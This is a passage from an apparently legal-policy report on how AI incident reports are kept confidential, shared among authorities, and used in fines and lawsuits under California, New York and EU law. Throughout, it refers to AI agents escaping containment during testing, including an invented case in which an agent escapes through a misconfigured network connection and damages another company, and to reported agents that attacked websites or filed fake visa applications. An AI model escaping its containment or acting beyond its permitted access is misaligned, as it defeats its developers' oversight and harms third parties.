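Most of these mistakes happen before anyone requests the file:

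- Marking only the cover letter. Staff separate attachments from letters, and whoever answers a request three years later may see only page 14. Each protected page needs a mark, and each protected passage needs a reason. Under many federal agencies' rules, the marking expires after ten years unless the company asks for longer.
- Marking everything. Federal agencies must release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and an official who finds the company's address stamped "trade secret" will doubt the other stamps too.
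- Publishing first. A company can't easily claim that it keeps a fact private after putting it in a blog post, a model's safety report or a conference talk. Its communications staff should see the list of protected passages before they write anything.
- Using the wrong form. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page collects public input on SB 53 and tells people not to include confidential information. It sends anyone with an incident report to the state's cybersecurity centre instead. A report left on the input form has not gone to Cal OES, so the class exemption may not cover it.
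- Sending extra copies. A courtesy copy emailed to a legislator or a city council comes under whatever records law applies there, and the covering message may not even mention confidentiality.
- Objecting without evidence. A lawyer's letter stating that release would be damaging gives the agency little to rely on and gives a judge even less. A short signed statement from the engineer or manager who knows how a competitor would use the information is worth more.

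## Who in government may see and use the file

An agency can share a report with legislators, prosecutors and foreign regulators even if the report is exempt from public-records requests. Some laws limit which officials may read a filing, and some list who may receive a copy. Hardly any limit how those readers may use it, although a developer's lawyers usually worry more that a filing will lead to a fine than that officials will read it.

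### California's need-to-know limit

Under the text of SB 53 at Counsel Stack, Cal OES must restrict "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. The rule appears alongside the separate channel for large developers' summaries of internal use, so it clearly covers those summaries and probably nothing else. But the phrase "any reports" is loose, and every incident report must state whether the incident arose from internal use. A developer whose unreleased model escaped during internal testing could therefore argue that the limit also covers its incident report. The developer can make that argument in one sentence of the filing but shouldn't rely on it.

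SB 53 doesn't define "need to know" or require a log of who opened a report. Its fines apply to large developers, so an official who reads a summary out of curiosity risks only workplace discipline and any penalties under other state laws.

Incident reports may have many more readers. They arrive through Cal OES's cybersecurity centre, whose members under state statute include the Highway Patrol, the Military Department, the Attorney General's office, the public universities, the FBI and the US Department of Homeland Security. Membership doesn't entitle anyone to read AI reports, but SB 53 doesn't prohibit Cal OES from sharing them with the other members.

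### Officials and outside experts in Brussels

Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects confidential information mainly by letting authorities collect only data that is strictly necessary. Authorities must also put "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" in place, according to the text at Mishcon de Reya, but the article sets no technical standard for them. It gives much stronger protection to the technical documentation of police and immigration authorities that build their own high-risk AI systems. That documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it. The article doesn't give private developers this protection, so a developer that wants officials to inspect something without taking a copy has to negotiate for it.

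Commission staff also have a duty of professional secrecy under Article 339 of the EU Treaty, even after they leave their jobs. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission about illegal practices in the company's vitamin business and asked it to keep his name secret. Officials later gave the company copies of documents that helped it identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him and convicted him of economic espionage. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held that the Commission had broken its duty and must pay half his losses. He bore the other half, partly because he had never warned officials that the documents could identify him. An employee who sends the AI Office a file should therefore point out any page that only a few people could have had.

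The European Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel that advises it under the AI Act, or through ordinary procurement. Article 3 of its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 requires it to consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider the candidate's earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with the provider under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

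The Commission has to consider these ties, but they don't automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban might exclude some of the people best able to do the work, since experienced evaluators often work with developers. METR, for example, worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

The Commission must check an expert's security protocols before the appointment. The expert must then keep those protocols in place, and is bound by Article 339 and by Article 78's rules on necessary data, security and deletion. The Commission may dismiss an expert whose protection of confidential information lapses or whose independence is in serious doubt. It may also, but need not, dismiss an expert if the provider's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert lacks the required qualities. Articles 3 and 4 don't require the Commission to tell the provider the expert's name before work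 starts, so a provider that might object should ask for it early.

The rules are weakest on the jobs experts take afterward. The regulation requires an accused company's outside advisers to report certain job moves for three years after an investigation, but it doesn't require the same of the Commission's own experts. An expert could spend a month studying one laboratory's safeguards and then take a contract with its rival. The duty of secrecy would still apply, but a breach would be very hard to detect if the expert passed on only a general sense of what works.

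### Passing reports on in California and New York

Cal OES or the Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and a frontier developer's cybersecurity before sending an incident report or a safety employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency. New York lets its office decide whether to weigh such risks.

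The practical difference may be small. A California official can strongly consider the risks and still send the report. SB 53 doesn't require the official to give written reasons, notify the filer or impose conditions on the recipient. A court could probably criticise an official who hadn't considered the risks at all, but the filer would first have to find out that the official had sent the report.

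Oddly, California's list of risks includes the developer's cybersecurity but not the victim's. To take account of an unrepaired flaw in another company's server, officials would have to treat it as a matter of public safety. The list also omits the risk that a transfer will expose an employee who reported a concern, even though officials may send on employee reports. Someone reporting to the Attorney General should ask in writing that the office remove identifying details from any copy it sends out.

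The list of documents officials may pass on doesn't include internal-use summaries. This omission and the need-to-know limit suggest that summaries should normally stay at Cal OES. But state agencies often have general powers to share information with each other, and the law doesn't expressly forbid sharing these summaries.

### Exchange with other authorities in the EU and abroad

Article 78 does not affect the existing rights of the Commission and national authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. The AI Office can therefore tell a national cybersecurity agency about a dangerous flaw without first resolving a dispute over trade secrets. When national authorities share confidential information, the recipient sometimes has to consult the authority that supplied it before disclosing it further. This requirement covers only certain high-risk systems that police, border, immigration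 or asylum services use, and only when disclosure would endanger public and national security.

The EU or a member state can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary and in line with international agreements. It must have a confidentiality arrangement with the foreign regulator that guarantees adequate protection. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, has no power to regulate AI companies, so it arguably doesn't qualify. A US federal agency with enforcement powers could qualify if the EU had a suitable arrangement with it.

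Article 78 doesn't give the company that filed the report a right to be consulted about these exchanges. The company can still tell the official who decides which countries or agencies it is worried about, and why.

### Fines based on the filer's own report

SB 53's reporting section doesn't stop California from using a report against the company that filed it. A large developer can be fined for failing to report, making certain false or misleading statements, or not following its own published safety framework, though having an incident is not itself a violation. A detailed report may supply evidence that the developer didn't follow its framework, and the dates in it may show that it was filed late. New York's law also appears not to limit how the state can use a report. Developers filing in Illinois should check whether SB 315 does.

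The EU has larger fines and more explicit language. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, and the root-cause analysis that the Code requires could help to prove negligence. The implementing regulation keeps the Commission's internal documents from an accused company, but allows the Commission to disclose and use information "necessary to prove an infringement". The Commission can also order urgent measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight. For a company about to release a new model, an order keeping it off the market could cost more than a fine.

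European case law offers some protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents, even if they helped to prove an infringement, but could not force a company to give answers that admitted one. The same rule would probably apply to demands under the AI Act, but it would do little for a signatory of the Code that had already described its own mistakes in a routine report.

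In another competition case, the Court ruled in 1992 that Spain's competition authority could not use banks' confidential replies to the Commission as evidence against the banks. The authority could still open its own investigation based on the replies, because officials did not have to pretend they had never read them. The competition rules at the time expressly limited use of the replies to the purpose of the Commission's request. Article 78 has no equally clear limit, but it does require authorities to delete data they no longer need for its original purpose, so a company could argue for a similar restriction.

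In the United States, companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, but their employees do. NIST cannot fine a developer that reports voluntarily, but the report may reach federal officials who can. According to the National Law Review (2026), the Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. The task force includes the FBI and will coordinate civil and criminal cases, develop guidance on prosecutions and act as the department's main contact with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The memorandum that created the task force lists companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct among the task force's targets. It doesn't establish a route for incident reports to reach prosecutors, but prosecutors would now know whom to ask for them.

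### The November liability advice

On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force discussed legal relief for companies, but accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reported that the task force was encouraging regulators not to act against companies that suffer cyberattacks when AI overwhelms their defences. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, described ways to get critical-infrastructure providers to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, and listed reporting standards for AI developers as a separate topic.

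AI companies might benefit under the version an unnamed official gave Bloomberg. According to Shorouk News' account of it, *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, went further and described relief for AI companies whose own models carry out attacks.

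The relief was most likely meant for victims of cyber incidents, though a developer could benefit when it is the victim. Bloomberg's official said that the standards agencies use to judge companies after a cyber incident may be out of date. That is a good reason to be lenient with a company whose defences were reasonable until recently, but a poor one to excuse a developer whose agent did the attacking. The task force also showed developers little leniency in October, when it expected them to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. MeriTalk reported that the task force's head, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

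Even a victim has reason not to rely heavily on the advice. The task force did not say whether new rules would follow, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Federal agencies usually have five years to seek civil penalties, so an agency could wait out a 12-month pause and then bring a case. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs don't have to follow the advice. Legal experts cited in *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) thought that plaintiffs could sue the company that created a rogue agent, the one that deployed it or the one it breached.

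The task force met six AI companies again on 3 December. The account in Aktuálně.cz's *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce* (2026) covers auditors and an independent oversight committee, but not liability. A developer that wants protection before it reports should ask the agency for a written commitment and check whether the agency has the power to give one.

### Candour and negligence

The argument for a use limit, like the argument for confidentiality, is that engineers will write more frankly if they are protected. Logs exist whether or not engineers are frank, but regulators can't easily tell from them why nobody acted on an alert. Aviation regulators have accepted this argument for decades, and they waive penalties for many pilots who report their own mistakes. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 law that was due to lapse in December 2026, gave companies some protection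 when they shared data about threats.

A use limit may protect the companies that most deserve a penalty. A developer that had ignored several warnings could file a thorough confession and then bar the regulator from using any of it. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, makes a related objection to a Senate telecoms bill in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. He argues that limiting technology companies' liability and states' power to enforce the law against them could make a bad problem much worse just as AI is uncovering software flaws faster. Butler is criticizing a broader protection than a use limit, but the worry about weaker incentives applies to both.

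The effect of a use limit also depends on what companies fear. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company the size of the fictional Larkmoor, so removing it would hardly change what the company's lawyers advise. Lawsuits, lost customers and a delayed product launch would cost far more, and limiting how regulators use the report would prevent none of these except perhaps the delay. In the EU, where a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would cost Larkmoor $60 million, the same limit would be worth much more to the company, but the public would give up a much stronger deterrent.

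Fear of fines seems to be only part of the reason developers disclose incidents late. According to CNA, developers in 2026 often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In many of these cases it was doubtful that any reporting law applied, so a promise not to fine developers would probably have changed little.

The scope of the promise matters more for AI than for most industries, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Under a strong form of protection in American criminal law, prosecutors may not use compelled testimony or anything they find by following it. If a regulator gave an AI incident report that protection, it could also lose the use of the logs, since it would often learn of them from the report. The Australian parliamentary committee's proposal is narrower because it leaves room for independent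 investigation, but it would need a rule for attachments. If attaching logs to a report made them unusable, a developer could protect its most damaging evidence by attaching it.

A sensible compromise would protect the company's explanations and early guesses, but not its logs, test results or emails from before the incident. The protection would cover only reports that arrive on time, and would exclude deliberate falsehoods. The regulator could still fine a negligent company, but would have to prove the negligence from the company's records, which would take longer than quoting its own admission. That delay seems acceptable if the explanations improve, which a government could check by comparing reports from before and after the change.

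### The invented file's readers in California

Suppose Larkmoor files its California report on 18 March 2027 with a long supporting analysis. In one sentence, Larkmoor admits that an engineer noticed the misconfigured network connection on 22 February, a week before the agent escaped, and left it for a scheduled repair. The table below shows where that sentence may go.

| Invented reader | How the report gets there | What the reader could do with the sentence |
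|---|---|---|
| Cal OES reviewers | Larkmoor files it | Ask why the repair waited |
| Other members of the cybersecurity centre | Cal OES shows it to them | Check for similar faults, or open inquiries under their own powers |
| Attorney General | Cal OES sends a copy | Compare it with Larkmoor's published framework and sue |
| Governor's office | Cal OES or the Attorney General sends a copy | Press Larkmoor to act, or propose new rules |
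| Legislature | The same | Question Larkmoor's managers at a hearing |
| Another state agency, such as the privacy regulator | The same, if the agency is "appropriate" | Open its own inquiry into Pellan's booking records |
| Federal agencies | The same | Compare it with Larkmoor's public claims about safety, or refer it to prosecutors |

The Attorney General poses the clearest legal threat. If Larkmoor promised in its framework to repair containment faults before testing starts, the sentence is evidence that the company broke its own rules. If the framework doesn't mention repairs, the sentence is embarrassing but may not show a violation of SB 53.

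The Federal Trade Commission might be more interested in what Larkmoor had told its customers. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the Super Intelligence Force, according to Shorouk News, so he could quickly learn of a report that reached the task force. Once a federal agency has a copy, SB 53's list of recipients no longer limits who else can receive it, and federal officials could share it with another government if federal law allowed.

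Larkmoor's next internal-use summary may describe the same fault, but far fewer people would see it there, because the summary is restricted to those who need to know and isn't on the list of documents for onward sharing. Larkmoor would do better to keep the admission in the incident report, add the date of the repair, and leave out the engineer's name, which none of the report's recipients needs at first. A cautious lawyer might prefer to move the admission to the summary and send only the four required items as the incident report. That would be lawful if the short report were accurate, but it would hide the most useful fact from the officials reviewing the incident, perhaps for months.

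Pellan has the strongest interest in the sentence, because it could support a claim for the $180,000 in repairs. SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include victims, so Pellan will have to ask a court for the information unless Larkmoor volunteers it or an official finds another ground for sharing it.

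## When an accused company or a court needs the file

A company that faces a fine must be able to answer the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may be another company's secret. Suppose the European Commission accuses a developer of testing a model carelessly and relies on a rival's account of how to run such tests safely. The developer can't reply properly without seeing the account, but the rival didn't write it for a competitor to read. A court has a similar problem when the victim of a break-in sues and asks for the logs of the AI agent involved.

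The EU and the United States use much the same compromise, in which outside lawyers and experts read the full documents and promise not to show them to their client. In Europe this group is called a confidentiality ring. American judges create one with a protective order, which specifies who may see the evidence in a lawsuit and how they must handle it.

### From preliminary findings to a reply

Before the European Commission fines a developer under the AI Act, it must send the developer preliminary findings that explain what it thinks the developer did wrong. Article 7 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can't exceed 50 pages. Annexes count towards that limit unless they contain only evidence, such as logs, so a developer can't use them to extend its argument beyond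 50 pages.

Under Article 8, the developer can ask for the file only once it has the findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with confidential passages redacted. It also picks outside lawyers, economists and technical experts for a ring, and gives the Commission their names in advance. The ring can normally read the whole file unredacted, apart from the internal papers and correspondence of the Commission and other authorities. The Commission decides whether the ring reads the documents electronically or at its offices. If the ring would cause disproportionate delay or work, the Commission can rely on redacted copies instead for some or all of the file.

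Ring members may use information from the file only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. A lawyer who learns from the file that a rival has copied the client's patented method can't tell the client.

This also prevents the lawyers from showing the evidence to the people who understand it best. If a rival's document describes a network setting as standard practice, one of the developer's engineers might see that the setting would have ruined the test, but the lawyers can't show her the document. Within a week of getting access, the ring's members may ask for a non-confidential version for the client, or for more people to join the ring. The Commission agrees only in exceptional cases, when the defence can't do without this wider access. It first asks whoever supplied the document for consent, and sets the terms itself if they refuse.

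### How the deadlines fit together

In the invented case, suppose the Commission accuses Larkmoor of negligently failing to contain its model. The findings cite a document from Vantry, an invented rival, about how it isolates models during testing. The members of Larkmoor's ring think one redacted passage shows that Vantry's method would not have stopped this escape either, and want Larkmoor's engineers to see it.

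| Invented date in 2027 | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 September | Larkmoor receives the findings and asks for the file | No access before this date |
| Monday 13 September | The ring gets access | None for the Commission |
| Monday 20 September | The ring asks for the passage | One week from access |
| Wednesday 22 September | The Commission tells Vantry it intends to disclose the passage | None for the Commission |
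| Monday 27 September | Larkmoor's reply is due | At least 21 days from the findings |
| Wednesday 29 September | Vantry objects | One week from the Commission's notice |
| Friday 1 October | The Commission overrules the objection | None for the Commission |
| Friday 8 October | The engineers can see the passage | At least one week from the decision |

The passage arrives 11 days after the reply is due. Even if the Commission had opened the file on the first day and answered every letter immediately, the three one-week periods could have used up all 21 days. The Commission may well allow more than the minimum in a technical case. If it doesn't, Larkmoor should ask for an extension before 27 September, as Article 13 allows, and say which document it is waiting for.

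### How a supplier can lose control of a secret

Under Article 9, the Commission must tell people who supplied documents for the proceedings that a ring may read those documents. Anyone who supplied a document voluntarily counts as having agreed. The wording covers documents the Commission obtained for proceedings it had opened, so it is less clear whether someone who filed an incident report months earlier also counts as having agreed. This may not matter much, since the ring can normally read the whole file.

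The deemed consent affects outside evaluators most. The Commission's compulsory requests under Article 91 go to developers, so an evaluator like the invented Oakline would usually submit evidence voluntarily. Oakline could still ask for redactions in the version Larkmoor receives. But if Oakline missed a deadline set by the Commission for justifying that request, the Commission could treat Oakline's test questions as not confidential. Larkmoor might then receive them unredacted and could train its next model on them.

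These rules partly address an earlier complaint about the AI Act. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci argued that Article 78 let companies claim trade secrecy with little evidence and delay enforcement indefinitely, and proposed giving them 30 days to substantiate their claims. The regulation has no standard limit, but it lets the Commission set one and gives it a useful sanction. Gauci also cites a 2025 judgment against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which the Court of Justice held that an authority or court, not the company, decides whether information deserves protection.

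In exceptional circumstances, Article 8 lets the Commission withhold or redact a document even from the ring, if it finds that the likely harm to the party that supplied the document outweighs the document's importance to the defence. This test suits an employee whose memo would identify her, since the ring consists of people her employer is paying. But the article doesn't mention harm to the public, so the test is badly suited to dangerous information. If instructions for making a pathogen leaked, the public would suffer far more than the evaluator that supplied them. Anyone filing such material should cite Article 78, which protects public security, and ask the Commission to show it only at the Commission's offices.

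### Cost and delay in earlier EU cases

The ring comes from competition law, where the traditional method is to give the accused company a redacted copy of nearly everything on the file. To do this, officials may have to settle thousands of confidentiality claims with dozens of suppliers, so rings and supervised data rooms developed as a shortcut. The 2023 procedural rules for the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, made the ring the normal method. The AI regulation follows those rules closely but allows a little more time to reply than they do, since they can give platforms as little as 14 days.

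The replies are only a small part of the time these cases take. Apple received preliminary findings under the Digital Markets Act in June 2024 and a €500 million fine ten months later. In the Google Shopping case, run under the older competition procedure, the same stage took more than two years, from April 2015 to June 2017. The newer procedure looks faster, but two cases are weak evidence, and both totals include negotiations and drafting as well as work on the file. A confidentiality ring also moves some of the cost from officials to the accused company, which has to pay outsiders to read everything.

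A mistake over disclosure can get the whole decision annulled. In 2013 the Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its competitor TNT, relying partly on a statistical model of prices. The Commission had changed the model without showing UPS the final version. The EU's General Court annulled the decision for that reason in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2019, by which time FedEx had bought TNT.

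The UPS case creates a problem for AI evaluations. If the Commission fines a developer because its model scored badly on a secret test, the developer will want to see the prompts and the grading method, which the Commission may have deliberately hidden from it. The Commission could call them internal documents and refuse access, but a court might annul a fine based on a test that nobody outside the Commission could check. It would be safer to show the prompts to the developer's outside experts and then retire any question that the developer itself has to see.

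### Protective orders in American lawsuits

An exemption from public-records requests doesn't keep a document out of a lawsuit. In the invented case, Pellan could sue Larkmoor and ask for the agent's logs and Larkmoor's report to Cal OES. Larkmoor would have to hand over whatever is relevant and not privileged. In federal court, a judge can issue a protective order for good cause.

These orders often have two levels of access. Employees of the other side who are working on the case may read documents marked "confidential". Only outside lawyers and approved experts may read those marked "attorneys' eyes only", though some judges also let in-house lawyers read them if they take no part in competitive decisions such as pricing or product design.

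Lawyers tend to overuse the stricter mark because doing so carries little risk for them. In the New York litigation over OpenAI's use of copyright works, OpenAI had agreed to review up to 667,000 documents by July 2025. The newspapers reserved the right to challenge individual "attorneys' eyes only" labels. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles the exchange of evidence in those cases, told the parties to file a revised protective order if they settled their dispute (Wang, 2025, *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc*).

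### Inspecting OpenAI's training data

Some evidence is too valuable to copy even for outside lawyers. In 2024 a group of authors suing OpenAI in California agreed on terms for inspecting its training data, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). They could read it at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no network connection. Visitors had to show identification and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes but couldn't copy data into them. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a magistrate judge adopted the protocol. In the New York case, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code on similar terms, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

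A party that inspects evidence on its opponent's machines can lose its work. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the New York court that OpenAI engineers had erased their search results from an inspection computer. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, and the lawyers said they had to redo a week's work. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a system change the newspapers had requested. An inspection agreement should specify who backs up the visitors' notes and results, and should bar the host's engineers from using the machine.

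### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

The New York judges took a different approach to ChatGPT conversations. The newspapers wanted a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) proposed to search the sample for runs of words that matched the newspapers' articles and hand over only those conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that she had adequately weighed users' privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

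A full sample is better evidence than search results because it shows how often something happens. If ChatGPT copied an article in one conversation per million, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 20 examples, and the newspapers could estimate the rate. Search results give examples without a total, and miss any copying the search wasn't designed to catch. OpenAI could also use the other conversations in the sample, which may support its argument that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things.

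In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to agree on a method for removing users' identities, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Evidence that surfaces in one case is often requested in another, and Wang also granted access to parts of a journal by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that had come to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman.

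In July the newspapers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and of misstating for two years how well it could search its own data, and they asked the court to punish it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). OpenAI called the allegations blatantly false. By August it was fighting a sanction that could stop it from relying on the 20 million conversations itself, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the main question, whether training on the articles was fair use, was also undecided on 2 November.

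Litigation is an expensive way to get logs. The New York Times had spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies by July, though that covers far more than the dispute over logs and includes a separate case against Perplexity. A company like Pellan, with $180,000 in repair bills, would not litigate on this scale.

### Sealing and private review

A protective order mainly covers documents that the parties exchange. Once someone files a document in court, the public has a presumptive right to read it, and anyone who wants it sealed has to justify that. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that newly unsealed records in the New York case in September 2026 included a message in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products.

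On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal a shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, except for practical instructions on making explosives or other weapons and one person's name, as Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reported. The government of British Columbia, a school district and private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over the shooting, which killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge in February. The plaintiffs had to file most of the unredacted complaints publicly by 8 December. The parties still have to propose redactions to the full logs.

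OpenAI had argued that publication could harm the Canadian police investigation. The police knew of the request but took no position, and the provincial government opposed sealing. Corley also found a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate when the press had already reported many of the conversations, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). A developer that wants to protect a regulator's investigation should therefore ask the regulator to tell the court directly how publication could harm it, and request redactions line by line.

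A judge can also read a disputed document privately (called in camera review in the United States) before deciding whether the other side may have it. This works well for a ten-page memo but badly for agent logs millions of words long. A judge may also be unable to tell whether a set of laboratory instructions is dangerous. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert or a special master to help, usually at the parties' expense.

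### Showing legal advice to a regulator

After an incident, a developer's lawyers often interview staff and write a memo on what went wrong and who could sue. Attorney-client privilege normally keeps that memo from private plaintiffs. But privilege depends on confidentiality, so a company usually loses it by voluntarily showing a privileged document to an outsider. American courts have disagreed about whether a regulator counts as an outsider.

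In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), a law firm had investigated whether a company bribed its customers' purchasing agents. The company gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission under a subpoena, and a customer suing the company then asked for the report. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several midwestern states, held that the company had waived privilege only towards the agency. The court worried that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

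The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected this idea of selective waiver in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). The case arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. A lawyer for the creators' heirs said that a former colleague had stolen his files, and he gave copies to federal prosecutors so they could investigate. The prosecutors promised not to share them with outsiders, but the court held that he had lost the privilege anyway. It reasoned that privilege exists so that people will be frank with their lawyers, and that selective waiver would only encourage them to be frank with the government. Providing the files under a subpoena didn't preserve the privilege, because he had asked for the subpoena himself.

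Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question agree with the Ninth Circuit. A federal court would apply the state's privilege rules to a state-law claim, such as Pellan's hypothetical negligence claim, but a California appeals court had already reached a similar result in *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004). Congress has protected banks that show privileged documents to their supervisors. AI developers appear to have no such protection, so a promise of confidentiality from CAISI or Cal OES would not reliably keep a memo from Pellan.

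European investigations also put privilege at risk. In competition cases, the Commission recognises privilege only for independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, so it can demand a memo written by a developer's in-house lawyers or its California law firm. Madden, in *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege*, discusses privilege as a possible ground for withholding documents from the AI Office. If the Commission insists on seeing the memo, the developer should object in writing and produce it only under a formal order, because American courts are less likely to find a waiver when a company was compelled to disclose.

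Routing everything through lawyers doesn't solve the problem. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, the bank's law firm hired a security company to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give customers the resulting report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared it with about 50 employees and four regulators. Logs, dates and test results aren't privileged. A developer should write a factual report that it is prepared to see in court, send that to the regulator, and keep its lawyers' advice in a separate document that no agency receives.

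### Weights, agent logs and hazardous results

Confidentiality rings were designed for documents such as price lists, which do little harm unless a competitor sees them. They suit agent logs fairly well once someone has removed personal data and any working attack commands. The ring or the plaintiff's lawyers should get the complete logs of an incident, or a random sample if there are too many, and run their own searches. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR missed most of the relevant activity, which is a strong reason not to let the developer choose the logs.

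Reading logs of this size also requires AI tools. If a ring member uploads a rival's documents to a commercial model, the company that runs the model may receive them, and that company could be the accused developer or another competitor. The terms should require members to use a model that runs on an isolated machine.

Weights should stay on the developer's premises. The rules for source code are a good start, but unlike source code, weights are a list of numbers that a lawyer can't learn much from reading. The isolated machine must therefore be powerful enough to run the model, and the experts should be able to bring their own tests. If the only dispute is which version the developer tested, a hash is enough to settle it without opening the weights.

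Hazardous test results are the worst fit for a confidentiality ring. Outside lawyers can be trusted with trade secrets because they could lose their licences for leaking them, but nobody has vetted them to handle a toxin recipe, and each extra copy is dangerous whoever holds it. In most disputes, the parties need to know only how many answers were correct and who graded them. A neutral specialist can check a few answers on site and report the result. The redactions in the Tumbler Ridge case suggest that an American judge would accept this approach for the public record.

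The ring's greatest weakness in AI cases is its members' ties to AI developers. An expert who can judge whether a developer got the best performance from its model, or whether its safeguards were reasonable, has probably worked for a leading developer or hopes to. The EU regulation bars the accused company's employees from its ring but doesn't automatically bar a consultant to another developer. An expert who later joins a competitor has to confirm that they no longer have the documents, but will still remember what was in them. Companies take that risk seriously. *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* (Schliep, 2026) reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI used former Apple employees to get secret information.

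The shortage is much worse for some questions than for others. Thousands of security consultants can read a server log and tell whether a network was properly isolated, and most have never worked for an AI laboratory. In the invented case, they could assess most of what Larkmoor disputes about its faulty connection. Very few people can say whether Oakline's test measured the model's real abilities. Larkmoor's ring could use an academic who agrees not to consult for any developer for a year or two, and Larkmoor would have to pay for the lost work. If nobody suitable accepts, the Commission would do better to have an independent expert answer a short list of written questions from both sides than to admit a rival's consultant.

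## What incident reporting in aviation, medicine and infrastructure offers

Pilots, hospitals and utilities have reported mistakes and break-ins in confidence for years, under laws that settle in advance who may read a report and what they may do with it. American AI developers mostly have to negotiate such terms or guess at them. But each law grew out of a particular fear, and an AI company's fears are different. Pilots worry about losing their licences, hospitals about malpractice suits, and utilities about someone learning where their networks are weak.

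### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA, which had no power over them, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

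A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a description of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may phone the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the part of the form that identifies the reporter, return it to them and keep no copy. They also remove details that could identify the flight. If the hazard still exists, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Many reports go into a database that anyone can search.

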